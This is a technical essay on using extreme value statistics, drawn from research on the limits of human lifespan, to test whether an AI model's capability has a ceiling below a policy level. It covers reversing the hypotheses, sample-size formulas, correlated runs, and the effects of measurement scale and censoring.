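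The test would have little chance of detecting another kind of limit, in which the hazard stays constant until age 120 and then rises so steeply that nobody lives past 125. Under a constant hazard, only about one of the 2,419 people in the pooled sample would be expected to reach 120, so the data would look almost the same with or without this limit. The test's power against a limit at 125 would therefore drop from 0.99 to little more than the false-alarm rate of 5%. Many readers will find such a late and sudden limit biologically implausible, and they may well be right, but the test provides no evidence against it.

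### What do false ages do?

Errors in age records can hide a limit on lifespan. Newman (2018), in *Errors as a primary cause of late-life mortality deceleration and plateaus*, found that errors in fewer than one record in 10,000 are enough to produce a plateau in death rates at old ages. Such rare errors matter because people whose ages are recorded correctly die faster than people who are younger than recorded, so the errors make up a growing share of the survivors.

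For example, suppose that one recorded 90-year-old in 10,000 is really 80, and that one true 90-year-old in 100,000 lives another 20 years, compared with one true 80-year-old in 100. People with false records are then 1,000 times as likely to reach a recorded age of 110, and they make up about 9% of those listed at that age. Their lower death rate pulls down the average and makes the hazard look flatter than it is.

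Newman concluded that ageing doesn't slow down in old age and that human longevity has a finite limit, but the second conclusion doesn't follow from the first. If correcting the errors removes the plateau in death rates, the rates may follow a Gompertz curve, which rises exponentially with age but sets no maximum lifespan.

Researchers disagree about how serious the errors in the lifespan data are. Wachter (2018), in *Hypothetical errors and plateaus*, replied that Newman's model implies implausibly high error rates at extreme ages. Officials had collected birth certificates for Italians past 110, and Italy's system of registering births rules out the clerical mistakes that Newman assumed. Gavrilov and Gavrilova (2019), in *Late-life mortality is underestimated because of data errors*, agreed that the Italian records past 110 seemed good but considered those from 105 to 109 uncertain.

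They also checked 930 American death records of people born in 1900, searching for each person in early censuses, birth certificates and military files. The share of ages they could not confirm rose from 17% at 105 to 35% at 109 and over. When they kept only confirmed ages, the hazard of death rose with age instead of appearing to level off. These percentages don't carry over to the pooled test, because an unconfirmed age isn't necessarily false and the American file had not had the kind of checking the IDL requires.

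Still, the pooled test used ages that were checked less thoroughly for people below 110. Of its 2,419 people, 1,290 were Italian or French and had no recorded life past 110. The Italian institute had checked the ages of the Italians in this group but did not require birth certificates for them, and in France only some of the people below 110 had gone through validation. The simulations assumed no errors, so if false ages flatten the hazard in the real data, the true power is lower than the published figures.

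A single false record can do more damage to an estimate of the limit itself. Under a generalized Pareto distribution with endpoint ι, any age above ι has a probability density of zero. The likelihood of a candidate endpoint is the product of the densities of all the observed ages, so one age above ι makes the whole product zero. Suppose the true limit is 118 and 2,418 records are correct, but a clerk recorded one death at 112 as a death at 122. Every candidate below 122, including the true limit, now has a likelihood of zero. The estimated limit and the lower end of its confidence interval must therefore both be at least 122, however many correct records there are.

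Jeanne Calment's age is the highest in the lifespan data. Gavrilov and Gavrilova discuss an old suspicion that her daughter took over her identity. They say a DNA test could settle the question, but that most scientists accept the record. Leaving Calment out changes the pooled estimate of average survival by at most about 0.01 years, so the evidence for a constant hazard doesn't depend on her, but her record alone rules out every limit below 122 years.

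## Why must the test be turned round before it can support a ceiling on an AI system?

The lifespan test used "no limit" as its null hypothesis, and the failure to reject it counted against low limits. An evaluator claiming a ceiling wants to show the opposite, that a limit exists and lies below the policy level. Failing to reject "no limit" can never support that claim. The evaluator has to use the null hypothesis that the model can reach the policy level, and collect data that reject it.

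### Where the burden of proof lies

Drug researchers have the same problem when they want to show that two formulations of a drug work equally well. Finding no significant difference isn't enough, because a trial with a handful of patients would rarely find one even if it existed. *Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the Two One-Sided Tests*, a paper on planning such trials, notes that failing to reject "no difference" does not necessarily support equivalence.

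The usual remedy is to swap the hypotheses. Researchers choose the largest difference that would be too small to matter, take as their null hypothesis that the true difference is larger, and claim equivalence only if they can reject that hypothesis. *Bayesian Hodges-Lehmann tests for statistical equivalence in the two-sample setting* explains that this procedure combines two one-sided tests, because the difference could be too large in either direction. A ceiling claim needs only one test, with the null hypothesis that the endpoint is at or above the policy level, or infinite, and the alternative that it is below that level.

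When the test is turned round, the null hypothesis is that the model can reach the policy level, so an evaluator who makes too few runs will fail to reject it and cannot claim a ceiling. If the null hypothesis were that the model cannot reach that level, the same evaluator would get a clean result simply by making too few runs. This matters in practice because current tests are in general "not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability", according to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025).

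The table below shows what an evaluator may say after each kind of test. For the lifespan test, high power means a good chance of detecting a ceiling at the policy level. For the reversed test, it means a good chance of rejecting the null hypothesis if the true ceiling is at a stated level below the policy level.

| Result | Lifespan test (null: no ceiling) | Reversed test (null: ceiling at or above the policy level, or none) |
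|---|---|---|
| Rejects, high power | A ceiling exists, but it may be above the policy level | The ceiling is below the policy level |
| Rejects, low power | The same, on weaker evidence | The same, on weaker evidence |
| Does not reject, high power | Any ceiling is probably above the policy level | The ceiling is probably above the stated level; no ceiling claim |
| Does not reject, low power | Nothing either way | Nothing either way |

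A rejection is weaker evidence when the test has low power, because a false alarm is then a more plausible explanation. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, a test with a power of 0.88 is about 18 times as likely to reject the null hypothesis when the alternative is true as when the null is true (0.88/0.05). With a power of 0.2, it is only 4 times as likely (0.2/0.05).

A high-powered lifespan test that does not reject is the result most open to misreading, because "a high-powered test found nothing" may sound reassuring. Suppose the 2,419 lifetimes in the pooled test were runs of an AI model and the ages were scores. The best run scored 122, and the policy level is 125. The test does not reject "no ceiling", and its power against a ceiling at 125 is 0.99. This is strong evidence that the model's ceiling, if it has one, is above the policy level, even though no run has reached that level.

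The evaluator might still be able to support a rate claim. At the constant hazard that Belzile and colleagues estimated from the pooled data, only about one in 200,000 runs that pass 108 would reach 125.

### Why an upper bound is harder to get than a lower one

*How much can a human being lift?* (Leonelli, 2026) gives the example of a weightlifter who lifts 185 kg and then misses 190 kg, but might have managed 188 kg. The success bounds the lifter's strength more firmly than the miss does.

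Endpoints have the same asymmetry. If the scoring is correct, the largest observation is a firm lower bound on the endpoint, but no single observation can give an upper bound. The upper bound has to come from how quickly results become rarer above the threshold, which the shape γ describes.

The upper confidence bound is infinite when the data cannot rule out very distant endpoints, which is often the case. When the generalized Pareto distribution is fitted with a candidate endpoint ι above a threshold u, γ equals −σ/(ι − u). As ι grows, γ approaches zero and the fitted curve approaches the exponential distribution, which has no endpoint. The likelihood therefore levels off at that of the exponential instead of falling to zero. So if a test does not reject the exponential, it does not reject very distant endpoints either, and the bound is infinite. Failing to reject "no limit" therefore rules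 out a ceiling claim at any policy level, if both tests use the same significance level.

Claiming that a ceiling lies below a policy level requires more than rejecting "no limit". Suppose the threshold is a score of 10, the scale is known to be 1 and the policy level is 20, so that a ceiling at the policy level means γ = −0.1. From about 450 exceedances, an evaluator estimates γ at −0.15 with a standard error of 0.04. The estimate is 3.75 standard errors below zero, which is strong evidence that a ceiling exists. But it is only 1.25 standard errors below −0.1, and a one-sided test at the 5% level needs 1.645. The best estimate of the ceiling is 16.7, but the 95% upper bound is 21.9, so the evaluator can claim that the model has a ceiling but not that it is below 20.

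The corresponding lower bound in this example is 14.6, so the bounds are 2.1 below the estimate and 5.2 above it. They are uneven, although the error in γ is symmetric, because the headroom is −1/γ, which grows faster and faster as γ approaches zero.

Real data can be much more lopsided. In the 2021 review, Belzile and colleagues fitted each country's lifetimes above age 108 separately. Only the Japanese data gave a 95% interval for the limit that ended below 180 years.

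The headroom formula also explains why symmetric intervals did so badly in the simulation on the Japanese records, where the true limit was 124.3 years. The simulated lifetimes past 110 had a scale of 1.546 years and γ = −0.108. If all 513 lifetimes in a dataset were complete, the standard error of γ would be about 0.04. With the scale held fixed, an estimate of γ one standard error too low puts the limit at 120.5 years, and an estimate one standard error too high puts it at 132.5. For errors of two standard errors, the limits are 118 and 163 years. When the estimate is a little under three standard errors too high, it turns positive and the limit disappears, as happened in about 0.3% of the simulated datasets.

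The downward bias in the simulation is dangerous for a ceiling claim because it tends to put the ceiling below levels that the model can reach. Coarse measurement was a much smaller problem. Recording age only in whole years barely changed the distribution of the estimates, so evaluators whose scores come in steps of about two-thirds of σ should lose little precision if γ is negative.

The textbook cut-off and a threshold that is too low also bias the test towards finding a limit. This bias did not weaken the argument against a lifespan limit, but it would make a false claim of a ceiling more likely. An evaluator should therefore take the cut-off from simulations and check that the estimated ceiling does not increase as the threshold rises.

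Turning the test round also reverses which scoring errors are safe. If a grader wrongly accepts a solution, the model's apparent ceiling rises, which makes a ceiling claim harder to support. Wrongly rejecting a valid solution can hide the result that would have refuted the claim.

Sprinting provides an example of a bound on the best possible performance. In *Accurate Estimates of Ultimate 100-Meter Records*, Einmahl and He (2025) used times from thousands of top athletes between 1991 and 2023. For men, they estimated the fastest possible time at 9.56 seconds, just ahead of the world record of 9.58, with a 95% confidence bound of 9.49. The data therefore support the claim that no man from this population can run 100 metres in 9.4 seconds, but they don't rule out 9.5. For women, the estimate was 10.34 seconds and the bound 10.20, against a record of 10.49. A ceiling claim corresponds to the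 bound, which in both cases is at least roughly twice as far from the record as the estimate is.

### Runs in place of people

To apply these methods to an AI model, an evaluator would treat each run as a person, the level it reached as the age at death, and a model or test suite as a country. A run still making progress when its budget ran out would be censored, like an Italian still alive when the collection period ended.

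This transfer is inferred from two literatures because no study appears to have calculated the power of a test for a model's ceiling. Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) came closest in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*. They searched for the best prompts for a small model, Qwen3-8B, on six benchmarks and wanted to know how much higher the scores could go. They first tried to estimate the endpoint of the score distribution with extreme value methods, but dropped the approach because the fitted endpoint on every benchmark was simply the best score observed. One known cause of this is γ falling below −1. The generalized Pareto density then rises without bound towards the endpoint, so moving the endpoint closer to the largest observation always improves the fit.

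Spangher and colleagues then fitted curves to the scores as the search added instructions to the prompt, and took the level at which each curve flattened out as the ceiling. Later prompts in the same search should have exceeded a 95% bound at most 5% of the time, but they exceeded this one 27% of the time, and 56% on the worst benchmark. Forcing the ceiling to be at least as high as the best score so far, and fitting only when there were eight or more points, cut the figure to 2.4% over the next eight steps. But in the final fits, on five of the six benchmarks, the forced ceiling was again just the best score seen. These are ceilings on a model's average score over the prompts that one search can produce, so they don't directly limit the score of a single run, but they show how easily a fitted ceiling can be too low.

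The comparison between people and runs is weakest in assuming that observations are independent. One person's death at 112 is almost no evidence of when another will die, whereas repeated runs of a model on the same task share its strengths and weaknesses. Leonelli measured the effect of repeated observations in results from 5,040 weightlifters, some of whom appeared in more than 30 competitions. Treating every result as independent counts 30 results from one champion as 30 separate pieces of evidence about a limit on strength, when they are closer to one. On that assumption, the probability that men's strength has a finite limit was 0.93 for the snatch and close to 1 for the clean and jerk. Linking each athlete's results reduced these probabilities to 0.82 and 0.79.

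Leonelli recovered a probability above 0.999 by also modelling failed attempts and the weights that athletes chose to try. Those choices are informative because lifters know roughly what they can lift. The result also depends on how much of the variation between attempts is assumed to be luck. Leonelli set this variation at 2% of the weight on the bar, using outside evidence on the repeatability of maximal strength. When the model instead estimated it from the competition data, it attributed much more of each result to luck and gave no limit for the men's snatch.

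Leonelli defines a lifter's capability as the weight the lifter would raise half the time on a first attempt, so a lucky lift can exceed it. But a ceiling on an AI system's capability has to be high enough to cover lucky runs as well.

Pooling is also harder to justify for AI systems. All humans may share a biological limit, but there is no comparable reason for two AI models to share a ceiling, and two test suites may measure different skills. Without pooling, an evaluator is like a researcher with only one country's records.

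### The choice of scale

Capability, unlike age, has no natural unit, and the choice of scale affects γ. Wadsworth, Tawn and Jonathan (2010) showed this with North Sea wave heights in *Accounting for choice of measurement scale in extreme value modeling*. They estimated γ at −0.12 for the heights, which implies a finite maximum. Engineers may care more about the drag force on a structure, which is proportional to the square of the height. For the squared heights, the estimate was +0.11, which implies no maximum. Neither 95% interval included zero, yet the conclusions contradict each other, because if height has a maximum, so does its square.

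For distributions whose true limiting shape is zero or negative, raising the measurements to a power leaves that limiting shape unchanged. No real sample reaches the limit, however. Wadsworth and colleagues derived an approximation for the levels that samples do reach. If σ is the scale at a level u, raising the measurements to the power λ changes the shape by about

$$(\lambda - 1)\,\frac{\sigma}{u}.$$

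Changing the measurement scale has a negligible effect in the lifespan data. With a scale parameter of 1.41 years at age 108, analysing the square of age would change γ by only 0.013. The effect could be larger in AI evaluations, where exceedances could be much larger relative to the threshold and the competing measurement scales differ by more than a square.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale of capability and difficulty. The data determine this scale only up to a shift and a stretch, neither of which affects γ. But Ho and colleagues also related capability C to a model's time horizon, the time that people typically need for tasks that the model completes at a given success rate:

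$$\text{time horizon} = e^{3.69\,C - 4.58}.$$

By the same reasoning as for powers, an exponential conversion of this kind adds about 3.69σ to the shape γ near the threshold. Suppose an evaluator scores each run by the difficulty of the hardest task it completed, and the exceedances on this capability scale have σ = 0.1 and γ = −0.2. The estimated ceiling is then 0.5 units above the threshold. If the evaluator converts the same results into human working time, γ near the threshold rises to roughly +0.17, which implies no ceiling. Yet a real ceiling 0.5 units above the threshold would still exist on the new scale, at about 6.3 times the working time at the threshold. The two estimates conflict because the evaluator fits the same family of curves on both scales, and that family cannot be exactly right on both.

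Percentage scores create a different problem because they end at 100% by construction, so finding an endpoint reveals nothing about the model. Spangher and colleagues note that on benchmarks with fixed correct answers, the best conceivable prompt would trivially score 100%. Uncapped scores avoid this problem. On *The Endless Exam* (2026), a benchmark of mathematical constructions, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 180.06 with tools, and the scoring allows a later model to go higher.

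An evaluator can limit the freedom in choosing a scale by fixing it before seeing the results, preferably using the scale on which the policy level was defined. Repeating the analysis on other reasonable scales would show whether the claim depends on that choice. Wadsworth and colleagues propose estimating the power λ along with the other parameters, so that forecasts of extremes include uncertainty about the scale. For a ceiling claim, this would usually raise the upper bound, and the evaluator would need more exceedances to bring it back below the policy level.

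## How many extreme observations does a ceiling claim need?

An evaluator needs a few hundred exceedances to support a ceiling claim when the model's true ceiling is close to the threshold and far below the policy level, and thousands or tens of thousands in less favourable cases. A formula for large samples shows how this number depends on the positions of the true ceiling and the policy level.

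### The formula

Headroom is awkward to calculate with because it becomes infinite when there is no ceiling. Its reciprocal, r, is easier. If r is zero there is no ceiling, and the larger r is, the closer the ceiling lies to the threshold. Two values of r enter the formula:

- r₁ describes the true ceiling. It is the scale σ divided by the distance from the threshold to the ceiling, which equals −γ.
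- r₀ describes the policy level. It is σ divided by the distance from the threshold to the policy level, or zero if the evaluator only wants to show that some ceiling exists.

The next ingredient is the accuracy with which a sample locates an endpoint. Smith (1987), in *Estimating Tails of Probability Distributions*, worked out the large-sample behaviour of maximum likelihood estimates, which are the values of γ and σ that make the observed exceedances most probable. Drees, Ferreira and de Haan (2004), in *On maximum likelihood estimation of the extreme value index*, restate Smith's variances. For n independent exceedances they are

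$$\operatorname{var}(\hat\gamma) \approx \frac{(1-r)^2}{n}, \qquad \operatorname{var}\!\left(\frac{\hat\sigma}{\sigma}\right) \approx \frac{2(1-r)}{n}, \qquad \operatorname{cov}\!\left(\hat\gamma, \frac{\hat\sigma}{\sigma}\right) \approx -\frac{1-r}{n},$$

where the hats mark estimates. The estimated distance to the endpoint is −σ̂/γ̂, so its reciprocal is −γ̂/σ̂. Multiplying this by the true σ gives an estimate of r, and combining the three terms gives its variance:

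$$\frac{(1-r)^2 + 2r^2(1-r) - 2r(1-r)}{n} = \frac{(1-r)^2(1-2r)}{n}.$$

The last term on the left is negative because the two errors partly cancel. A sample that makes the scale look too large also tends to make γ look too negative, and these errors move the endpoint in opposite directions. The standard error of the estimate is therefore s(r)/√n, with

$$s(r) = (1-r)\sqrt{1-2r}.$$

As the burden of proof lies with the ceiling claim, the null hypothesis is that r is at most r₀. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate rejects it when the estimate is more than 1.645 standard errors above r₀. For 80% power, the estimate has to clear that line in four samples out of five when the true value is r₁, so r₁ must lie a further 0.84 standard errors above the line:

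$$r_1 - 0.84\,\frac{s(r_1)}{\sqrt n} = r_0 + 1.645\,\frac{s(r_0)}{\sqrt n}.$$

Solving for n gives the required number of exceedances:

$$n \approx \frac{\left[1.645\,s(r_0) + 0.84\,s(r_1)\right]^2}{(r_1 - r_0)^2}.$$

The formula holds only when r is below 1/2, which means a headroom above 2. Drees and colleagues note that maximum likelihood estimates behave irregularly when γ is −1/2 or lower. At r = 1/2 the formula for s(r) gives zero, which would imply that a sample could locate the endpoint without error.

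### What it costs to rule out a policy level

The table gives the number of exceedances for several cases, with all distances measured from the threshold in units of σ. The last column assumes that 5% of runs exceed the threshold, so each exceedance takes 20 runs.

| True ceiling | Claim | Exceedances | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Some ceiling exists | 118 | 2,400 |
| 10 | Some ceiling exists | 540 | 11,000 |
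| 20 | Some ceiling exists | 2,300 | 46,000 |
| 5 | Ceiling is below 20 | 180 | 3,600 |
| 5 | Ceiling is below 10 | 340 | 6,800 |
| 5 | Ceiling is below 7.5 | 680 | 14,000 |
| 5 | Ceiling is below 6 | 2,400 | 48,000 |
| 10 | Ceiling is below 20 | 1,900 | 37,000 |
| 10 | Ceiling is below 12 | 15,000 | 300,000 |

The number of exceedances needed to show that any ceiling exists grows roughly with the square of the headroom, because a distant ceiling barely changes the results an evaluator can observe. Doubling the headroom from 5 to 10 multiplies the number by 4.6, and doubling it again multiplies it by 4.3. Each exceedance raises the log-likelihood of the curve with a ceiling, relative to the best exponential curve, by r − ln(1 + r) on average. For a headroom of 5, a typical exceedance therefore multiplies the likelihood ratio in favour of a ceiling by only about 1.018, and the ratio reaches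 about 8 after 118 exceedances. For a headroom of 20, the multiplier is 1.0012.

The number of exceedances needed also rises steeply as the policy level approaches the true ceiling, because the difference between r₁ and r₀ is squared in the denominator. If a model's true ceiling is 5, ruling out a policy level of 10 takes 340 exceedances, and ruling out 6 takes seven times as many. Coding evaluations follow the same inverse-square rule when they compare averages. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a power analysis in which detecting a gain of two percentage points takes about 9 runs of a benchmark, and detecting a gain of one point takes about 36.

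Even several hundred exceedances can be too few to claim a ceiling. In the earlier example, the evaluator had about 450, the policy level was 10 above the threshold, and the best estimate of γ was −0.15. If that estimate was exactly right, the evaluator had only about a 36% chance of being able to claim a ceiling below the policy level. An 80% chance would have required nearly 1,500 exceedances.

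No sample is large enough to support the claim if the model has no ceiling, or if its ceiling is at or above the policy level. In those cases, an evaluator who fixes the sample size in advance will make a false claim at most 5% of the time, however many runs there are. An evaluator who repeats the test after every batch of runs and stops at the first rejection has many chances to make a false claim, so the error rate can exceed 5%.

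A developer whose model really does have a ceiling might not accept a 20% chance of failing to show it. Raising the power to 90% means replacing 0.84 with 1.28, which increases the number of exceedances needed from 340 to about 450. A regulator might find the 5% risk of a false ceiling claim too high. Cutting that risk to 1% while keeping the power at 80% takes about 570 exceedances.

All these figures depend on r₁, which nobody knows before the evaluation. A small pilot study helps little because its estimate is too imprecise. With 50 exceedances and a true r of 0.2, the standard error is about 0.09, so the estimated headroom could easily be 3 or 10. It is safer to decide how far below the policy level a ceiling would have to be for the claim to be useful, and to plan the sample for that distance.

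### Does the formula match the lifespan study?

Belzile and colleagues estimated the power of their tests by simulation, which gives a check on the formula. For France, the scale above age 108 is 1.41 years and a limit at 130 lies 22 years above that threshold, so r₁ is 0.064. The null hypothesis was that there is no limit, so r₀ is zero. With 1,204 people, the formula gives a power of 0.75, compared with 0.60 in the simulation.

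The formula overstates the power in every case:

| Data | Limit at 125: formula / simulation | Limit at 130 | Limit at 135 |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, above 108 | 0.93 / 0.82 | 0.75 / 0.60 | 0.57 / 0.45 |
| Italy, above 108 | 0.54 / 0.45 | 0.36 / 0.32 | 0.27 / 0.24 |
| IDL, above 110 | 0.85 / 0.75 | 0.61 / 0.51 | 0.44 / 0.37 |

At a limit of 130, the French sample performed as the formula predicts for a sample of about 850 people, or 70% of its actual size. The Italian sample performed as predicted for one 85% of its size, and the IDL for one 79% of its size.

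Incomplete observation explains part of the gap. The formula assumes that the evaluator sees every exceedance in full, but the French data are truncated at the end of 2016. Someone who turned 108 at the start of 2014 appears in the data only if they died within three years. The analysis corrects for this by dividing the probability of that person's age at death by the probability of dying within the three years. This removes the bias, but their record then gives almost no information about survival past 111.

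The Italian sample lost less information, because a censored lifetime still shows that the person lived at least that long. In a separate simulation, Belzile and colleagues found that censoring caused a negligible loss of power in a test for differences between Italian men and women.

The rest of the gap comes from the cut-off. The formula uses the textbook value of 1.645, but the team used a stricter one found by simulation, which lowers the power.

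An evaluator should expect a similar loss if some runs hit a time or token budget before finishing. Treating those runs as complete would be worse, because it would make high results look rarer than they are and could suggest a ceiling that exists only because of the budget. Ignoring truncation and censoring had a similar effect in Belzile and colleagues' analysis of Italians past 107. It lowered the estimated average survival from 1.45 to 1.25 years, and the two confidence intervals did not overlap.

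### From exceedances to runs

The share of runs above the threshold can change the number of runs needed as much as the headroom does. If 1% of runs exceed the threshold instead of 5%, the 340 exceedances take 34,000 runs instead of 6,800. The share is even smaller in *On E-Backtesting* (2026), a study of tests for forecasts of financial losses. Its largest simulated samples had 6,000 observations, but on average only six of them exceeded the level that separates the worst 0.1% of losses from the rest.

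Benchmarks with difficult tasks yield few high scores too. *PhysDesignBench* (2026) tests AI agents on designing optical chip components and grades the designs on a continuous scale. The best performer, GPT-6 Astra, scored at least 0.75 on three of the 16 original design tasks, so a threshold of 0.75 would give three exceedances from one pass through those tasks.

Repeating tasks gives more observations, but attempts at the same task are not independent. The usual measure of this dependence is the intraclass correlation ρ, the share of the total variation in results that comes from differences between tasks. Repeated attempts are as informative as attempts at new tasks when ρ is 0, and add nothing when ρ is 1, because every attempt at a task then gives the same result.

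Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, divide the variance of an average score into a part from differences between tasks and a part from differences between attempts. With T tasks, m attempts at each and a total variance V for a single result, their expression can be rewritten as

$$\frac{V}{Tm}\,\bigl[1 + (m-1)\rho\bigr].$$

The first factor is the variance that Tm independent runs would have, so the evaluator needs to multiply the number of runs by the bracket. With 10 attempts per task and ρ = 0.3, the bracket is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. The evaluator then needs about 25,000 runs, spread over 2,500 tasks, instead of the 6,800 in the table.

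More attempts per task soon add little. However large m is, one task gives no more information than 1/ρ independent runs, which is 3.3 when ρ = 0.3. At that correlation, the 16 design tasks in *PhysDesignBench* could give no more information than about 53 independent runs. In an example from Mustahsan and colleagues, differences between tasks account for five times as much variance as differences between attempts. With a fixed budget of 400 runs, making 4 attempts at each of 100 tasks then gives a standard error 68% lower than making 40 attempts at each of 10 tasks.

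A correlation of 0.3 is close to the lowest that Mustahsan and colleagues measured. They ran models up to 64 times on each question of two benchmarks, GAIA, which tests reasoning and tool use, and FRAMES, which tests finding and combining information from documents. The correlations ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA and from 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES. GPT-4o had the lowest correlation on GAIA's hardest questions, where it answered 6.6% correctly. GPT-5 had a correlation of 0.63 on the same questions. At a correlation of 0.7, making ten attempts per task would multiply the number of runs needed by 7.3.

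Stronger models may be more consistent still. *cua-speedrun* (2026), a study of agents that operate a computer through its screen, ran GPT-6 Astra five times on the same 50 tasks. The average score was 91.62% in three runs, 89.62% in another and 87.62% in the last. If the tasks were pass-or-fail and the repeats independent, these averages would have a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points, but it was only 1.8. That implies a correlation of roughly 0.8 between repeats of the same task, which would make the 250 attempts worth about 60 independent ones. Related questions can also reduce the number of independent observations, even without repeats. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) notes that allowing for clusters of related questions can more than triple the standard error, in which case the same precision would require more than nine times as many runs.

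These correlations describe whole samples of scores, but for an endpoint estimate the factor depends on how many exceedances come from the same task and how similar their sizes are. Suppose 5% of runs exceed the threshold and ρ is 0.3, both for whether a run exceeds it and for how far. Each exceedance then shares its task with about three others instead of nine, and the factor falls from 3.7 to about 1.9. A factor of 3.7 is therefore a cautious choice for planning at that correlation. Once the results are in, the evaluator can estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole tasks instead of single runs.

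The correction is unnecessary if the claim concerns a single fixed task, because repeated attempts at that task are independent draws from the distribution the claim is about. *Identical Runs, Different Results* made 52 runs of each combination of agent and model on one task with a continuous outcome. That is a large sample by current standards, but if the threshold is set so that 5% of runs exceed it, only two or three of the 52 would do so.

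Cost can limit how many runs are feasible. On the *PhysDesignBench* tasks that re-create published designs, GPT-6 Astra's runs cost about $33 each, not counting the simulations that grade the designs. At that price, 6,800 independent runs would cost about $224,000, and the 25,000 runs needed with ten attempts per task would cost about $830,000.

### Starting lower to get a larger sample

Demographers cannot increase the number of people who reach 108, but they can enlarge their samples by including people who died younger. Böhnstedt, Gampe and Putter (2021), in *Information measures and design issues in the study of mortality deceleration*, calculated how much this helps. They studied how large a sample is needed to show that the rise in death rates slows down at high ages, not whether lifespan has a limit.

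In their model, each person's risk of death grows exponentially, as Gompertz described, but some people are frailer than others throughout life. The frail die earlier, so the survivors are increasingly robust and the average hazard rises more slowly. If v is the variance of frailty, the hazard x years after the starting age is

$$h(x) = \frac{a\,e^{bx}}{1 + v\,\frac{a}{b}\left(e^{bx} - 1\right)}.$$

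When v is zero this is the ordinary Gompertz hazard, so a test for deceleration is a test of whether v is above zero.

Deaths at younger ages help to measure the slowdown, even though it shows most clearly among the oldest people, because a and b have to be estimated from the same data. The younger deaths help to establish the exponential rise from which the older ages deviate. If a and b were already known, the oldest people would be the most informative. Böhnstedt and colleagues found that a sample starting at age 90 has less than half as much information per person as one starting at 80. It is also smaller, because many people die between 80 and 90. Starting at 90 instead of 80 therefore loses about 87% of the information in one of their main scenarios.

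They applied this to 20,917 French-Canadian women who had lived to at least 90. The death rates seemed to level off, but the test for deceleration gave a p-value of 0.12. Assuming that the estimated model was right, the power was only 0.29:

| Entry age | Women | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 20,917 | 0.29 |
| 85 | 43,126 | 0.61 |
| 80 | 70,085 | 0.90 |

The team calculated that the entry age would have to be 82 for a power of 80%. With an entry age of 90, their power formula implies that the study would need about 110,000 women, five times as many as it had. Whether to lower the entry age or add more women depends on how much each extra case costs. Researchers had to check every person's age against parish registers, and an evaluator may similarly have to pay an expert to grade each run.

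Lowering the threshold can similarly reduce the number of runs an AI evaluator needs. Take the case with a true ceiling of 5 and a policy level of 10, where 5% of runs exceed the threshold. If the evaluator lowers the threshold by one unit of σ and the generalized Pareto distribution still holds there, about 12% of runs exceed it. The required number of exceedances rises from 340 to 400, because the policy level is slightly harder to tell from the true ceiling when both are further from the threshold relative to the gap between them. But the required number of runs falls from 6,800 to about 3,200.

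This saving disappears if the distribution does not hold at the lower threshold. Drees and colleagues show that the estimate of γ then has a bias that depends on the share of observations above the threshold. Collecting more runs without changing that share narrows the confidence interval but does not remove the bias, so a large sample can produce a narrow interval that excludes the true value of γ.

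For example, a Gompertz hazard with no limit could produce the French estimate of −0.06 for γ above age 105. By the formula, if γ really were −0.06, about 1,600 exceedances would be enough to reject "no limit" in 80% of samples. The French data included 9,808 people past 105, so the test was almost certain to reject "no limit" whether or not human life has a limit. Böhnstedt and colleagues avoid this problem only by assuming that their model is correct from age 60 onwards, and they acknowledge that the exponential rise may not hold at much lower ages.

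### Small samples

The formula relies on approximations that improve as the sample grows, and it somewhat underestimates the number of exceedances needed when samples are small. A more careful large-sample calculation, using the likelihood ratio between the two fitted curves, gives about 150 exceedances instead of 118 for showing that a ceiling at 5 exists. The number rises from 540 to 600 for a ceiling at 10, and from 2,300 to 2,400 for a ceiling at 20. This calculation still doesn't account for the skewed statistics that Belzile and colleagues had to correct for.

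Hydrologists have long had to fit the generalized Pareto distribution to small samples of floods. A 1987 simulation study by Hosking and Wallis found maximum likelihood less accurate than two simpler methods for samples of fewer than 500 observations, according to *Some Parameter Estimators in the Generalized Pareto Model* (Ashkar and Tatsambon, 2007). The study's maximum likelihood algorithm also failed to find a solution in more than 41% of samples of 15 observations with γ = −0.4, but a later algorithm solved this problem.

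The simpler methods can put the ceiling below a score the model has already reached, which should disqualify them for ceiling claims. They choose parameters to match averages of the data, without requiring the endpoint to be at least as high as the largest observation. Ashkar and Tatsambon simulated 1,000 samples of 50 observations with γ = −0.2, which corresponds to a headroom of 5. The two methods gave an impossible endpoint in 4% and 10% of the samples. With 100 observations and γ = −0.4, they did so in 16% and 22%. Maximum likelihood never gave an impossible endpoint in these simulations. For distributions with a nearby endpoint, it was also about as accurate as the other methods in samples of 50 or more, so the evaluator can keep it and replace only the large-sample approximation.

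The evaluator can instead use simulation to find how many runs are needed. The first step is to generate many artificial datasets in which the ceiling is exactly at the policy level, and set the cut-off so that only 5% of them lead to a ceiling claim. The evaluator then generates more datasets, with the ceiling at the lower level they hope to demonstrate, and counts how often the claim succeeds. If the success rate is below 80%, the evaluator repeats the simulation with more runs in each dataset. The artificial data should match the planned evaluation in the number of attempts per task, the correlation between those attempts, the budget limits and the steps in the scoring scale.

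*On E-Backtesting* found its minimum sample sizes in this way, using 1,000 simulated datasets for each setting. With that many, an estimated power of 0.80 is accurate to within about 0.025. Simulating scores takes almost no compute compared with running a model. The formula is still useful for a first estimate, because it can show within a minute that a plan with 30 exceedances has no realistic chance of supporting the claim.

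## What happens when only the most extreme cases enter the sample?

The formula for the required number of exceedances assumes that every run above the threshold enters the dataset and that the evaluator sees how far it got. If the rule for selecting runs favours some results over others, the data can suggest a limit that doesn't exist or hide one that does. Collecting more cases under the same rule only makes the wrong answer look more precise. Statisticians can correct for this if they know the rule, and have worked out how to do so for lifespans.

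### Lives that cross the edge of the data

Demographers picture the problem with a Lexis diagram, which has calendar time on the horizontal axis and age on the vertical axis. Each life is a diagonal line. The Italian sampling frame is a strip covering ages 105 and up from the start of 2009 to the end of 2015, and the dataset includes only people whose lines cross it.

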